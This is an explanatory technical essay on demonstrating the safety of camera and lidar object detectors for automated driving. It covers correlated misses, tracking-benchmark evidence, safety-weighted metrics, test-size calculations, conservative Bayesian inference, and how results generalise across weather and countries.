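Now suppose that one person in 1,000 has something about them, such as a low umbrella, that makes the camera miss them in every image. If q is the share of such people and n is the number of images, the miss rate is

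q + (1 − q) · pⁿ

which comes to just over one in 1,000, or ten times worse than required. More images don't help. With 33 images instead of five, the rate is still one in 1,000, because it can never fall below q. A per-image test would hardly reveal the problem either, since these people raise the per-image miss rate only from 10% to 10.1%.

This matters even if no one is completely invisible to the camera. Suppose that for 90% of people, the camera misses the person in 2% of images, and for the other 10%, who are perhaps in deep shade, it misses the person in 82%. The average miss rate is still 10% per image. But even if the images of each person are independent, the camera misses about 3.7% of people in all five images. Averaging easy and hard cases before raising the result to a power always underestimates the rate at which the camera misses people in every image.

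One remedy is to do the calculation separately for different conditions. *The missing link* (2021) describes a safety-case method for automated driving in which engineers first identify the sequences of errors that would be dangerous. They then write a "linking expression" that puts an upper limit on the probability of each sequence, using the probabilities of errors in single frames. The expression can differ between conditions. The method also covers errors other than misses, such as repeatedly placing an oncoming car slightly out of position, which can lead to a wrong speed estimate and a dangerous left turn.

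Many analyses still assume independence. For example, the fault tree for emergency braking in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems* (2023) treats detection results at different times as independent.

There are good reasons to doubt that successive misses are independent. Motro and Ghosh (2019), in *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures*, argue that detection depends mainly on features of the object and its surroundings, which change little from one moment to the next. In one of their examples, a detector lost a car for three time steps, probably because the car was far away and its black surfaces absorbed laser light. Tracking software, which links detections over time, usually assumes that misses are independent. Under that assumption, with a miss rate of 5%, three misses in a row would reduce the estimated probability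 that the car exists from 99.9% to 11%. When Motro and Ghosh allowed for persistent misses, the estimate fell only to 87.5%.

### Evidence from tracking benchmarks

Tracking benchmarks show how common persistent misses are, because they follow each person through a video. They report recall, the share of individual boxes detected, and the share of people "mostly lost", whom the tracker followed for less than 20% of their time in view.

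Bloomfield and colleagues give results for MOT16, an older benchmark with 759 tracked objects. LMPR, one of the best trackers at the time, had a recall of 0.756, so it missed 24.4% of boxes. If those misses had been independent, LMPR would have mostly lost about one in 42,000 of the people in view for ten images, and almost nobody in view for longer. The actual figure was 21.9%. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that detectors may be missing the same objects in image after image, which "casts doubt" on any claimed benefit from using several images.

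Newer trackers miss fewer people but show a similar pattern. The table includes a 2025 result on the same benchmark from MOTChallenge, which publishes the rankings, and two results on a more crowded benchmark from its *MOT20 Results*.

| Tracker | Benchmark | Boxes missed | People mostly lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMPR | MOT16 | 24.4% | 21.9% |
| FastTracker | MOT16 | 15.9% | 14.2% |
| ByteTrack | MOT20 | 31.0% | 21.2% |
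| FeatureSORT | MOT20 | 18.4% | 11.4% |

People in these crowded videos often block each other from view, and a tracker can lose someone the detector found. The figures therefore can't be used to estimate q for a car's camera, but they are strong evidence that misses are not independent.

In *GateTrace*, He, Yu and Wong (2026) come closer to counting encounters. They drew virtual lines across the MOT20 videos and checked whether trackers reported each person who crossed. Three trackers that shared a detector reported 98.1% to 99.0% of crossings by people at least 75% visible, but only 38.9% to 46.7% of crossings by people less than 25% visible.

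A fourth tracker, BASE, which its developers had tuned on MOT20, still missed at least 65 of the 180 low-visibility crossings in the same videos. In 20 of these cases, He and colleagues could not link any box to the person within a second before or after the crossing. Some of these people may have had a box too inaccurate to link to them, but independent misses would almost never produce a gap that long.

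Even for clearly visible people, the three trackers missed 1% to 2% of crossings, which is at least 100 times the example camera's limit. The comparison is rough because a tracker must also follow the person across the line to report a crossing.

Tracking software can bridge some gaps by predicting where a person will be next. *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (2026) measured how often trackers kept reporting the right person in the right place through a one-second gap. The best two did so in 45.4% and 37.0% of cases, and the others in under 1%, unless they were given ground-truth information.

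Prediction also can't help with a person the detector has not yet found, and detectors often miss a person at the start of an encounter, when the person is far away and small in the image. *A Flow-based Credibility Metric for Safety-critical Pedestrian Detection* (2024) describes a typical case in which the detector first found a pedestrian 2.5 seconds before the potential collision. In Feifel and colleagues' example of a slippery road, a car at 50 km/h has to detect a pedestrian 45 metres away, about three seconds before reaching them. On that road, a first detection at 2.5 seconds would be too late, however reliable the detector was from then on.

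### What benchmark scores measure

Developers mostly compare detectors by scores that don't count encounters at all. The usual test of a box, that the detected box D and the true box G share at least half of their combined area, is a requirement of 0.5 on a measure called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = |D ∩ G| ÷ |D ∪ G|

Bloomfield and colleagues point out that a box 41% too large in both directions scores about 0.5, as does a box of the right size shifted by 18% in both directions. A box with twice the correct area can also score the same as one with half the correct area, although the smaller box leaves part of the person uncovered. *USC* (2022) addresses this by using the share of the true object that the box covers, together with a ratio of the predicted and true distances. But any such measure requires a predicted box, and the detector may not produce one in a dangerous miss.

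Average precision combines many boxes into one score. Testers lower the confidence threshold step by step and plot precision P against recall R. The average precision is the area under the curve:

AP = ∫ P(R) dR, for R from 0 to 1

Mean average precision (mAP) is the average precision averaged over all object classes, such as cars and pedestrians. Some benchmarks also average it over several IoU thresholds. "mAP@50" means the IoU threshold was 0.5.

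A detector with a high mAP can have almost any dangerous-miss rate. Suppose a pedestrian detector finds 95% of boxes with no false alarms and never finds the rest at any threshold. Its average precision is 0.95. It may never have a dangerous miss if it misses each person in only one image out of 20, but its dangerous-miss rate is 5% if it misses one person in 20 in every image of that person. mAP also depends on false alarms and covers many thresholds, although the vehicle will use only one.

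*ROD-Dataset* (2026), which tests obstacle detectors for a system that warns visually impaired pedestrians, recommends recall at a fixed threshold instead, because a badly placed box still produces a warning, whereas a missing box means that the user walks into the obstacle. The paper overstates the problem when it calls mAP "indifferent" to missing boxes, since they lower recall and therefore mAP. But it makes a good case for reporting recall separately for each class. People and cars make up 36.2% of the objects in its test images, so a detector could have a high overall recall and still miss every fire hydrant.

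A driver-assistance prototype from November 2026 shows that a benchmark score can be far from performance in traffic. Sapundzhi (2026) trained two detectors that scored 93.47% and 94.75% mAP@50 on validation images, then tested the whole system on 113 events from simulations and dashcam videos. The system detected 68 events (60%) at least 1.5 seconds before the point of conflict.

The detectors may not be at fault in all of the other 45 events, because the prototype has several functions besides object detection and some conflicts may develop in less than 1.5 seconds. The prototype did much better in the direction of travel, giving timely warnings in 47 of 50 events. Still, nobody could have predicted either result from the mAP scores.

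Sapundzhi's larger automated test counted a warning as false if no crash followed. Many of its video clips showed near misses, so it counted correct warnings about them as false alarms. Sapundzhi does not consider the resulting false-alarm rate of 76% to 83% reliable.

### Weighting misses by danger

Several researchers have tried to improve on these scores by giving more weight to the objects that matter most. The simplest method sorts objects into groups. *Risk Ranked Recall* (2021) reports recall separately for objects that pose an imminent risk of collision, objects that could collide with the car, and all other objects.

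Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2022), in *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, give each object a weight between 0 and 1. They combine three values: one for its present distance d, one for how close it will come if nobody changes speed or direction, and one for the time until then. Each value falls from 1 to 0 as the quantity approaches a limit that the tester sets. For distance, with limit D, the formula is

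κ_d = max(0, 1 − (d/D)²)

and the other two work in the same way. The overall weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t)

so a high value on any one of the three is enough to make it high.

Suppose the limits are 20 metres for both distances and 8 seconds for the time. A car 10 metres away that will pass within 2 metres in 2 seconds has values of 0.75, 0.99 and 0.94, and a weight of almost exactly 1. A car 18 metres away that is driving off has a distance value of 0.19 and zeros for the other two, so its weight is 0.19. "Safety-weighted recall" is roughly the total weight of the detected objects divided by the total weight of all objects.

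Ceccarelli and Montecchi used these weights to compare nine car detectors on nuScenes, a public set of driving recordings, under 1,500 combinations of limits. They counted a detection as correct if its centre was within a set distance of the car's true centre. With a distance of half a metre, their ranking differed from the ranking by average precision in 567 combinations. With 4 metres, it differed in 1,425. The detector with the best average precision often lost first place, so a developer who picks a detector by its benchmark score may not get the safest one.

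The weighted scores were generally higher than the ordinary ones because distant cars, which are the hardest to detect, count for less. A reader could easily mistake the higher scores for evidence of safety. Detecting about five cars that are driving away also adds as much to the score as detecting one that is about to hit you.

Gamerdinger, Teufel and colleagues (2025), in *EPSM*, try to prevent harmless detections from hiding a dangerous miss. They build on Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, who combined an object's speed, orientation, distance, size and potential for harm into one score. In the newer metric, an object's weight is its criticality C multiplied by the likely severity I of a collision. One part of the criticality depends on the time to collision (TTC), in seconds:

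C = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(3(TTC − 2.5)))

This is about 0.99 at 1 second, 0.5 at 2.5 seconds and 0.01 at 4 seconds. Severity comes from statistical models of real accidents. For pedestrians, these models use the car's speed and the pedestrian's age. The final score runs from 0 to 1, with the worst case counted 16 times and the next worst four times.

Gamerdinger and colleagues tested the metric on 159 accident scenarios, using a statistical model of a lidar detector in place of a real one. Average recall was 0.950, while the object safety score averaged 0.697 and fell as low as 0.019. In one scenario, the detector missed a car approaching from the left on a collision course. The safety score dropped from 0.74 to 0.04 over 28 frames, while the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, stayed between 0.76 and 0.93.

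The metric picks out the dangerous frames, but its average is hard to interpret. On Gamerdinger and colleagues' scale, an average of 0.697 counts as "good, low risk of bodywork damage", even though every scenario ends in a crash and some frames have scores that indicate a high risk of death. More importantly, none of these weighted scores is a probability. An engineer can use them to choose between detectors or find the worst misses, but can't compare 0.697 with a limit of one missed encounter in 10,000.

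### Counting misses by braking distance

For that comparison, engineers need a yes-or-no result for each encounter, which they can get from the vehicle's braking distance. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) does this for a car that has stopped in the road ahead. The software stops tracking the car after the detector misses it in nine consecutive images, and a physical calculation shows that five more misses lead to a crash. Fourteen misses are therefore dangerous in a row but may be harmless when scattered over a longer approach.

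This definition also shows how misleading it can be to assume that misses are independent. With a miss rate of 10% per image, the chance of missing the car in 14 given images would be 0.1¹⁴, or one in 100 trillion, if misses were independent. No test could confirm that figure, and it would be wrong if there were even one kind of car that the detector never recognised.

Standards leave much of this choice to the manufacturer. UL 4600 is a safety standard for autonomous products. According to Hoss and colleagues, the version they reviewed requires evidence of at least the false negative and false positive rates, and lets manufacturers add other relevant measures. A false negative rate per image would seem to qualify, although it could differ greatly from the rate of dangerous misses.

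For the example camera, testers would mark the last safe braking point in each recorded encounter, run the complete system, including any tracking software, and count one failure if it had not reported the person by that point. Testers would not have to assume how misses in successive images are related, but each encounter would count only once, however many images it contains. SMIRK's independent test included 87,012 images of pedestrians within 50 metres, which would be only about 2,600 encounters at 33 images each.

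## How many tests would it take to show that miss rate?

The simplest way to test the example camera is to run it through a fixed number of encounters and pass it only if it misses nobody. If its miss rate is p and the encounters are independent, the chance of n encounters without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers choose n so that a camera exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of passing:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

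If p is one in 10,000, n is 29,956. For any small p, n is close to 3/p. A camera with a higher miss rate than one in 10,000 would have less than a 5% chance of passing all 29,956 tests, so testers who see no misses say they have 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most one in 10,000.

Twenty cars, each driving eight hours a day with one encounter an hour, would collect this many encounters in about six months. That is expensive but possible, provided the encounters match the operational profile and nobody changes the model during that time.

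### Good cameras that fail the test

A test that allows no misses is the shortest, but it also rejects many cameras that meet the requirement. Testers can reduce this problem by allowing a miss or two in a longer test. The table shows how often cameras with different true miss rates would pass:

| Misses allowed | Encounters needed | Passes at 1 in 10,000 | Passes at 1 in 20,000 | Passes at 1 in 100,000 |
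|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29,956 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | about 47,400 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | about 63,000 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

A camera with half the permitted miss rate would fail the shortest test almost four times out of five. To be fairly sure of passing, a manufacturer needs a camera with about a tenth of the permitted miss rate.

Testers have to choose a row before they start (Berk, Kroll and colleagues, 2017, *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*). Suppose they instead plan for no misses, extend the test to 47,400 encounters after the first miss, and extend it to 63,000 after the second. A camera exactly at the limit would then pass 9.4% of the time instead of 5%.

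A camera that passes a test at 95% confidence can have less than a 95% chance of being good enough. Berk and colleagues give an example in which manufacturers submit 100 sensors, of which only 20 meet the target. Half of those 20 pass, and so do 5% of the 80 that fall just short, which is four. So four of the 14 sensors that pass, or 29%, don't meet the target. The confidence figure also depends on the test's assumptions being true. Bloomfield and colleagues would lower it to allow for doubts about those assumptions, but they describe how to calculate the reduction as a research topic.

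### A stop-sign detector with 148 permitted misses

Testers can allow many more misses when the target is less strict. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) consider a camera that detects stop signs in Germany. They want 99.99% confidence that the detector has at most a 0.002 probability, or one in 500, of missing a sign without warning that it might be wrong.

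The test uses 100,000 images, all containing a stop sign, because the target concerns only misses. A detector exactly at the target would miss about 200. To show with 99.99% confidence that it meets the target, a detector has to miss fewer than 149.

Kläs and colleagues then allow for use outside the test conditions, for example if the car crosses into France or if Germany redesigns its stop signs. They assume that this happens in 0.05% of uses and that the detector fails in every such use, since it hasn't been tested there. That leaves a target of about 0.0015 for the test itself, which would cut the permitted misses to about 105.

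The calculations assume each image is a separate trial, so many images of the same sign would make the evidence look stronger than it is. Raising the confidence level to 99.99% would increase the number of encounters without a miss that the example camera needs from 29,956 to about 92,100.

### Targets per hour

When the target is a dangerous failure rate of λ per hour, a detector that just meets it has an e^(−λt) chance of running for t hours without a dangerous failure. Setting this chance to 5% gives t ≈ 3/λ, so showing a rate below one in a million hours takes about 3 million failure-free hours, or about 340 years of continuous running for one vehicle.

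The same calculation gives the amount of failure-free testing for the upper limit of each safety integrity level:

| Level | Low demand: clean demands | High demand or continuous: clean hours |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 29 | 300,000 |
| SIL 2 | 299 | 3 million |
| SIL 3 | 2,995 | 30 million |
| SIL 4 | 29,956 | 300 million |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out that IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software most strongly at SIL 4, while another part of the standard notes that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. The recommendation is reasonable for a function that faces few demands, but hardly anyone could follow it for one that operates continuously.

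Engineers have known about this problem since at least 1993, when two papers described the limits of testing software in general. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system that is allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight, or about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait an average of 1.1 million years to see one failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies.

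They also considered whether testers could fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. In one experimental program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why testing and fixing software brings diminishing returns. The faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them helps less. In the paper's data from a command and control system, testers had to run the software almost 12 times as long to make its average time between failures 3.6 times longer. A fix may also introduce a new fault, and only another long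 run without failures can rule that out.

Both points apply to a trained detector, since developers will probably find its common blind spots early and retraining can create new ones.

Littlewood and Strigini concluded that no one could validate such extreme targets for systems that rely on complex software. They did not think the targets were unreasonable. Even at one failure in a billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one failure over 30 years.

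The example camera avoids the worst of this because its target is per encounter. In Butler and Finelli's example, each input takes a tenth of a second to test. Their one-in-a-billion target then needs 1.1 million years of testing if the system receives ten inputs a second, but only 16 days if it receives one a month. Testers can also replay recorded encounters much faster than cars can collect them, so they can test a retrained model without another six months of driving, as long as developers kept those recordings out of the retraining.

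### From software to road vehicles

Kalra and Paddock's 2016 study for the RAND Corporation made the same argument for self-driving cars, using the 2013 fatality rate for American drivers of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, report the study's result that a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as those drivers. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles an hour, day and night, would take about 12 and a half years to drive that far. Showing that the car's fatality rate is 20% lower than that of human drivers would take about 5 billion miles, because some fatalities would occur along the way and the test has to distinguish between two similar rates.

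Berk and colleagues applied the calculation to a single sensor, such as a radar or a lidar. For a target of one safety-relevant error in 10 million hours, they found that testers would need 19.2 million hours without an error. In their example climate, 960,000 of those hours would have to be in snow. They describe this as infeasible in most practical contexts. Testers can reduce the driving through importance sampling, which means seeking out difficult situations and correcting for how often they occur, but they then have to know that frequency.

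The rule 3/λ gives 30 million hours for the same target. Berk and colleagues get a lower figure because they use Bayesian statistics, which start with a "prior", a probability for each possible error rate, and update it with the test results. They chose a standard prior for someone who knows nothing about the rate. Another common choice, which treats all rates as equally likely, gives 30 million hours. Both priors are meant to represent ignorance, but their results differ by more than 10 million hours of driving.

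The choice of prior matters here because a test with no failures contains so little information about rare failures. It would hardly matter if the data included plenty of failures.

Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, show how much a prior that looks neutral can contribute to a reliability prediction. They consider software that has handled 4,602 demands without failure. If all failure rates were equally likely at the start, it would have a 99% chance of handling the next 46 correctly. They then keep only that prior's probabilities that the failure rate is below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, or higher. Under the least favourable prior that fits those three probabilities, the same 99% prediction needs 46,861 demands without failure, about ten times as many. The difference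 comes from the detailed shape of the original prior, which nobody had justified.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Conservative Bayesian inference deals with this by requiring only as much of the prior as the assessor can defend. For example, before the test, an assessor might be 90% confident that the camera misses at most one person in 100,000, but have no view on how probability is spread below or above that rate. Many priors fit this statement, and the method finds the one that gives the least confidence after the test.

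Zhao and colleagues prove that the worst prior has only two possible miss rates. Call the assessor's initial confidence θ, the better miss rate ε, and the limit to be shown p. After a test without misses, the worst case puts the probability θ at exactly ε, because that is the good camera least likely to produce a clean run. It puts the rest just above p, because that is the bad camera most likely to produce one. After n clean encounters, the confidence that the miss rate is at most p is then

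θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Solving for the n that gives a confidence of c, the assessor gets

n = ln[c(1 − θ) ÷ ((1 − c)θ)] ÷ ln[(1 − ε) ÷ (1 − p)]

For the example camera, p is one in 10,000, ε is one in 100,000 and c is 95%. An assessor with 90% initial confidence starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the camera is good and needs odds of 19 to 1. The test therefore only has to multiply the odds by 2.1, and each clean encounter multiplies them by about 1.00009. The results for different starting points are:

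| Initial confidence in 1 in 100,000 | Clean encounters needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 57,100 |
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |

The method needs fewer encounters than the ordinary zero-miss test if the assessor's initial confidence is above about 56%, and more if it is below. This comparison is loose, because the two kinds of confidence have different meanings. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for the RAND study's target. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that a self-driving car is 100 times safer than a human driver, 69 million miles without a fatality are enough to show that it is at least as safe as the human, instead of the RAND study's 275 million. With 10% initial confidence, it takes 476 million miles.

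The method can't support a claim stronger than the initial belief. Even after a billion encounters without a miss, the assessor in this example could not claim a miss rate of one in 200,000, because the initial belief allows for the good camera missing exactly one in 100,000.

### One miss

The saving in tests can disappear if the camera misses even one person. An assessor then has to consider a different worst case, in which a good camera would almost never miss a person, so the miss is strong evidence that this camera is not a good one.

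The extra testing required depends on the lowest miss rate the assessor considers possible. Suppose the assessor still starts with 90% confidence and can rule out miss rates below one in 10 million. By Zhao and colleagues' theorem, one miss raises the requirement from 8,300 encounters to about 76,600, well above the 47,400 of the ordinary test. If the assessor can only rule out miss rates below 10⁻¹⁵, the requirement is about 261,000. If they can't rule out a miss rate of zero, no amount of further testing restores their confidence.

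This result is harsh, but it follows from the assessor's own statement. An assessor who is "90% confident that it is better than one in 100,000" but doesn't say how much better lets a sceptic argue that such a camera would not have made this mistake. The assessor can avoid this by considering, before the test, how low the miss rate could plausibly be. Published benchmarks can help, because they show that even the best detectors still miss some people.

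Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, show that what the failure log records also matters. They consider a safety monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a danger, and an assessor who wants to limit the total rate of both. Whether the log separates the two kinds of error makes no difference until the first error occurs, and then it makes a great deal of difference.

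In their example, the monitor makes its first error after about 900 billion correct classifications. An assessor who knows the kind of error, and can set a lower limit on the rate of each kind, needs about 10 trillion more correct classifications to regain 95% confidence. An assessor who knows only that some error occurred needs about 10 billion more. If the assessor knows the kind of error but can set a lower limit only on the total error rate, no number of correct classifications is enough, because a good monitor might never make that kind of error.

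The theorems show that ignoring the kind of error and using a worst-case method gives a more optimistic answer than taking the kind of error into account, though an assessor might expect the opposite. For the example camera, a log that records "failure" without distinguishing misses from false alarms would be a poor basis for a claim, even with conservative statistics.

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) and *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extend the method to tests that may not be independent. In the 2026 paper's version of this analysis, an assessor with any doubt about independence gains confidence from a clean run at first but eventually loses it as the run gets longer. A very long clean run could also mean that conditions stayed easy throughout.

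### Retraining after the test

Developers often want to improve a detector after testing it. Zhao and colleagues extend their method to this case by asking how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one.

Suppose initial confidence was 90% and the old camera has since had 8,300 clean encounters. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all of those encounters count and no more are needed. If the assessor is 99% confident of this, the formula requires about 2,400 more clean encounters with the new version. At 80% confidence, it requires about 21,900.

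The assessor in the last case needs more encounters than the old camera did because a clean record for the old camera does nothing to reduce the 20% chance that the new version is worse. The old camera's test started from 90% confidence in the camera itself, whereas for the new version the assessor has only the statement that it is probably no worse.

An engineer may be able to justify 99% for conventional software by showing that a change affects only a few lines, but can't make that argument for a retrained model.

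### What could justify the prior?

The 8,300 figure depends on the 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on the share of similar systems, developed and checked in a similar way, that turned out to be as good as intended after long use, then lowering it to allow for weak data. Nobody has such a record for learned detectors at a miss rate of one in 100,000 encounters. In the crowd videos that He and colleagues analysed, trackers missed at least 1 in 100 clearly visible people.

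They also suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem without machine learning, which engineers can verify by conventional means. That could justify confidence in the whole vehicle, but it provides no evidence about the camera's own miss rate.

To justify the prior by testing, an assessor would need about 230,000 encounters without a miss to show a miss rate of one in 100,000 with 90% confidence. That is nearly eight times as many as in the ordinary test that the prior is supposed to shorten.

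Supporters of the method reply that testing is only one source of knowledge. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) say their work supplies the prior knowledge that the earlier papers assumed. They estimate how likely the model is to make a mistake when an input changes slightly, and repeat this across the range of possible inputs. They then weight the results by the operational profile, so that a weakness counts for more if it affects common situations. This gives an estimated probability of error for a random input, with a confidence limit.

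This evidence about the model goes beyond counting right and wrong answers, but it mostly concerns inputs close to ones that someone has already collected. A detector may give the same answer when an image of a pedestrian gets slightly darker or noisier and still miss everyone behind a low umbrella. If the developers have no images of such people, their operational profile probably leaves them out too.

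Salako and Muhammad propose a wider mix of evidence, including independent test results, how rigorously the system was developed and experience with comparable systems. Experts would use a formal procedure to turn this evidence into a probability, as they did for the American nuclear risk study NUREG-1150. The procedure makes their judgement open to inspection and less prone to bias, but it can't guarantee that the probability is right. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011), Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues argued that expert judgement will always play some part, because we can rarely be certain that a safety claim is true.

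That is a fair defence of using judgement, but it doesn't justify any particular number. In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that very strict targets require priors that strongly influence the result. For the example camera, nothing published so far supports starting at 90% rather than 50%, and that choice changes the number of encounters needed by about 24,000.

The assessor can avoid much of this argument by collecting more data. After 57,100 encounters without a miss, someone who started with only 10% confidence in the better miss rate would be 95% confident that the camera meets its limit. That is less than twice the length of the ordinary test, and a manufacturer with a modest fleet could do it. For a target of one failure in 10 million hours, the same person would need tens of millions of hours of data, which is more driving than a manufacturer could do.

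## When do test results misstate performance in service?

A test of 29,956 encounters without a miss supports a limit of one in 10,000 only if the encounters are independent, resemble those in service, have correct labels, and played no part in developing the camera. If one of these conditions fails, the formula still gives the same limit, but it is usually too optimistic. Kläs and colleagues argue that in most real projects, cleaning up test data until such faults are negligible would cost far more than is reasonable. They suggest estimating the faults and including them in the calculation instead.

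### Frames from the same clip

A second frame from the same video clip usually adds little evidence. Statisticians measure this with the effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would estimate an average as precisely as the correlated observations do. *Spatial phase coherence and its applications to masking and adaptive neighborhood sizing* (2026) uses the same definition for repeated radar images.

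Suppose N frames come in clips of m frames each, and the results of any two frames in a clip have a correlation of ρ. The variance of a clip's total is then 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent frames, so

N_eff = N ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

For 100,000 frames in clips of 100, with a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 50.5 and the frames are worth about 1,980 independent ones. The table shows other correlations, with the miss rate per frame that a test without misses would support at 95% confidence:

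| Correlation within a clip | Effective number of frames | Miss rate supported |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 0.01 | about 50,300 | 1 in 17,000 |
| 0.1 | about 9,200 | 1 in 3,100 |
| 0.5 | about 1,980 | 1 in 660 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 in 330 |

The last column is approximate because the formula is for the precision of an average, not the chance of seeing no misses. Even so, a correlation of only 0.01 halves the effective amount of data.

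Counting encounters instead of frames removes most of this problem, but the results of different encounters can also be correlated. If one car meets eight people in a day, it may meet all eight in the same fog. With a correlation of 0.05 between any two of those eight results, the example camera would need about 40,400 encounters instead of 29,956. The fleet of 20 cars would have to drive for more than eight months instead of six.

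The safest correction is to count each clip or each day's drive as a single case, which reduces the 100,000 frames to 1,000 cases. Testers could keep more of the data by estimating the correlation, but they can't learn how misses cluster from a test without misses. Another common method is to resample whole drives at random and see how much the score varies. This works for average scores but not for a test without misses, since every resample would also have no misses.

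### Other countries and other weather

A test result applies only where the mix of situations is similar to that in the test. *Traffic Light Recognition Using Deep Learning and Prior Maps for Autonomous Cars* (Possatti, Guidolini and colleagues, 2019) reports a traffic-light detector with an average precision of 0.85 on German test images, but 0.51 on American ones and 0.55 on Brazilian ones.

Unfamiliarity with the country can explain only the Brazilian result, because the training data included about 37,800 American traffic lights and 54,500 German ones. The data sets also differ in other ways, such as the cameras used, and it isn't possible to tell from the scores which difference mattered. Bloomfield and colleagues conclude that evidence for a sensor should include the sources of its training and test data.

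Weather can have a similar effect within one data set. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, trained a recent detector, YOLOv12, on American driving images and grouped its test results by weather and time of day. Their counts for people were:

| Conditions | People detected | People missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
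| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 23% |

These figures count people in single images, including people who appear small and distant, so they are not miss rates per encounter. The test included only 22 people in fog at dawn or dusk, so those results barely affect the overall recall, and the recall in those conditions is very uncertain.

Suppose the example camera's miss rate is one in 20,000 in dry weather and one in 1,000 in rain. If 2% of test encounters are in rain, the overall rate is about one in 14,500, which meets the limit. If 15% of encounters in service are in rain, the rate is about one in 5,200, almost twice the limit. Testers might not notice the problem, since a test of 29,956 encounters would include about 600 in rain, and the camera would have a 55% chance of detecting everyone in those 600.

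The correction is to estimate the miss rate separately for each situation and weight it by how often that situation occurs in service:

P(miss) = Σ (share of encounters in situation s) × (miss rate in s)

Herd and colleagues estimate miss rates with Bayesian statistics, so situations with little data keep a wide range of possible rates. Their method needs a reliable record of the conditions. When they deliberately moved clear-weather results into the fog group, the estimated recall in fog rose.

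Testers who don't know the mix of situations in service can instead show that the camera meets the limit in every situation, because it then meets the limit under any mix. This takes much more data. With five situations, each claim needs 99% confidence to give at least 95% confidence that all five are true. That takes about 46,000 encounters without a miss per situation, or 230,000 in total, many of which must be in rare weather.

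### A lidar detector in rain and at long range

Developers may also want to know whether a result from one condition applies in another. ISO 21448 requires them to evaluate conditions that could trigger hazardous behaviour, such as rain, but its example of a statistical argument assumes a single environment. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, October 2026) develops a test of whether results apply across conditions and uses it on detectors that find cars in lidar data.

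Each detector consists of four networks with the same design but different random starting values. It reports a car when at least three of them detect it. Patel and Jung calculate two measures of uncertainty for each detection. One rises when the networks' boxes differ in position and size, and the other rises when the networks' confidence scores for the car are low. The detector rejects any detection whose uncertainty is above a threshold.

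The performance target limits the share of accepted detections that are wrong, averaged over frames. It therefore covers false alarms and badly placed boxes, not missed cars. Patel and Jung set the threshold by a method called Learn then Test:

1. They choose a limit, such as 1%, and a list of possible thresholds.
2. Starting with the strictest threshold, they calculate an upper bound on the chance of seeing so few wrong detections if the true share were above the limit.
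3. If this bound is at most 5%, the threshold passes and they try the next, slightly looser one.
4. They stop at the first threshold that fails and keep the last one that passed.

If the recorded cases are independent, this procedure has at most a 5% chance of choosing a threshold that breaks the limit. The guarantee applies only to data like those used to choose the threshold.

To test another condition, testers keep the threshold unchanged and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong detections in that condition. The target holds if the whole interval is at or below the limit, and fails if the whole interval is above it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

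Patel and Jung used two public sets of driving recordings, KITTI and nuScenes. They transferred thresholds between near and far objects, between clear weather and rain, and between the two data sets. The transfer between data sets also changed the detector, because they trained a separate one for each. They repeated the analysis with five random splits of the data.

With every frame treated as independent, 168 of the 240 outcomes were conclusive. At a limit of 1%, the only threshold that failed in all five divisions was one moved from nuScenes to KITTI. At a looser limit of 10%, thresholds often failed when moved from near to far objects or from clear weather to rain, but held when moved the other way.

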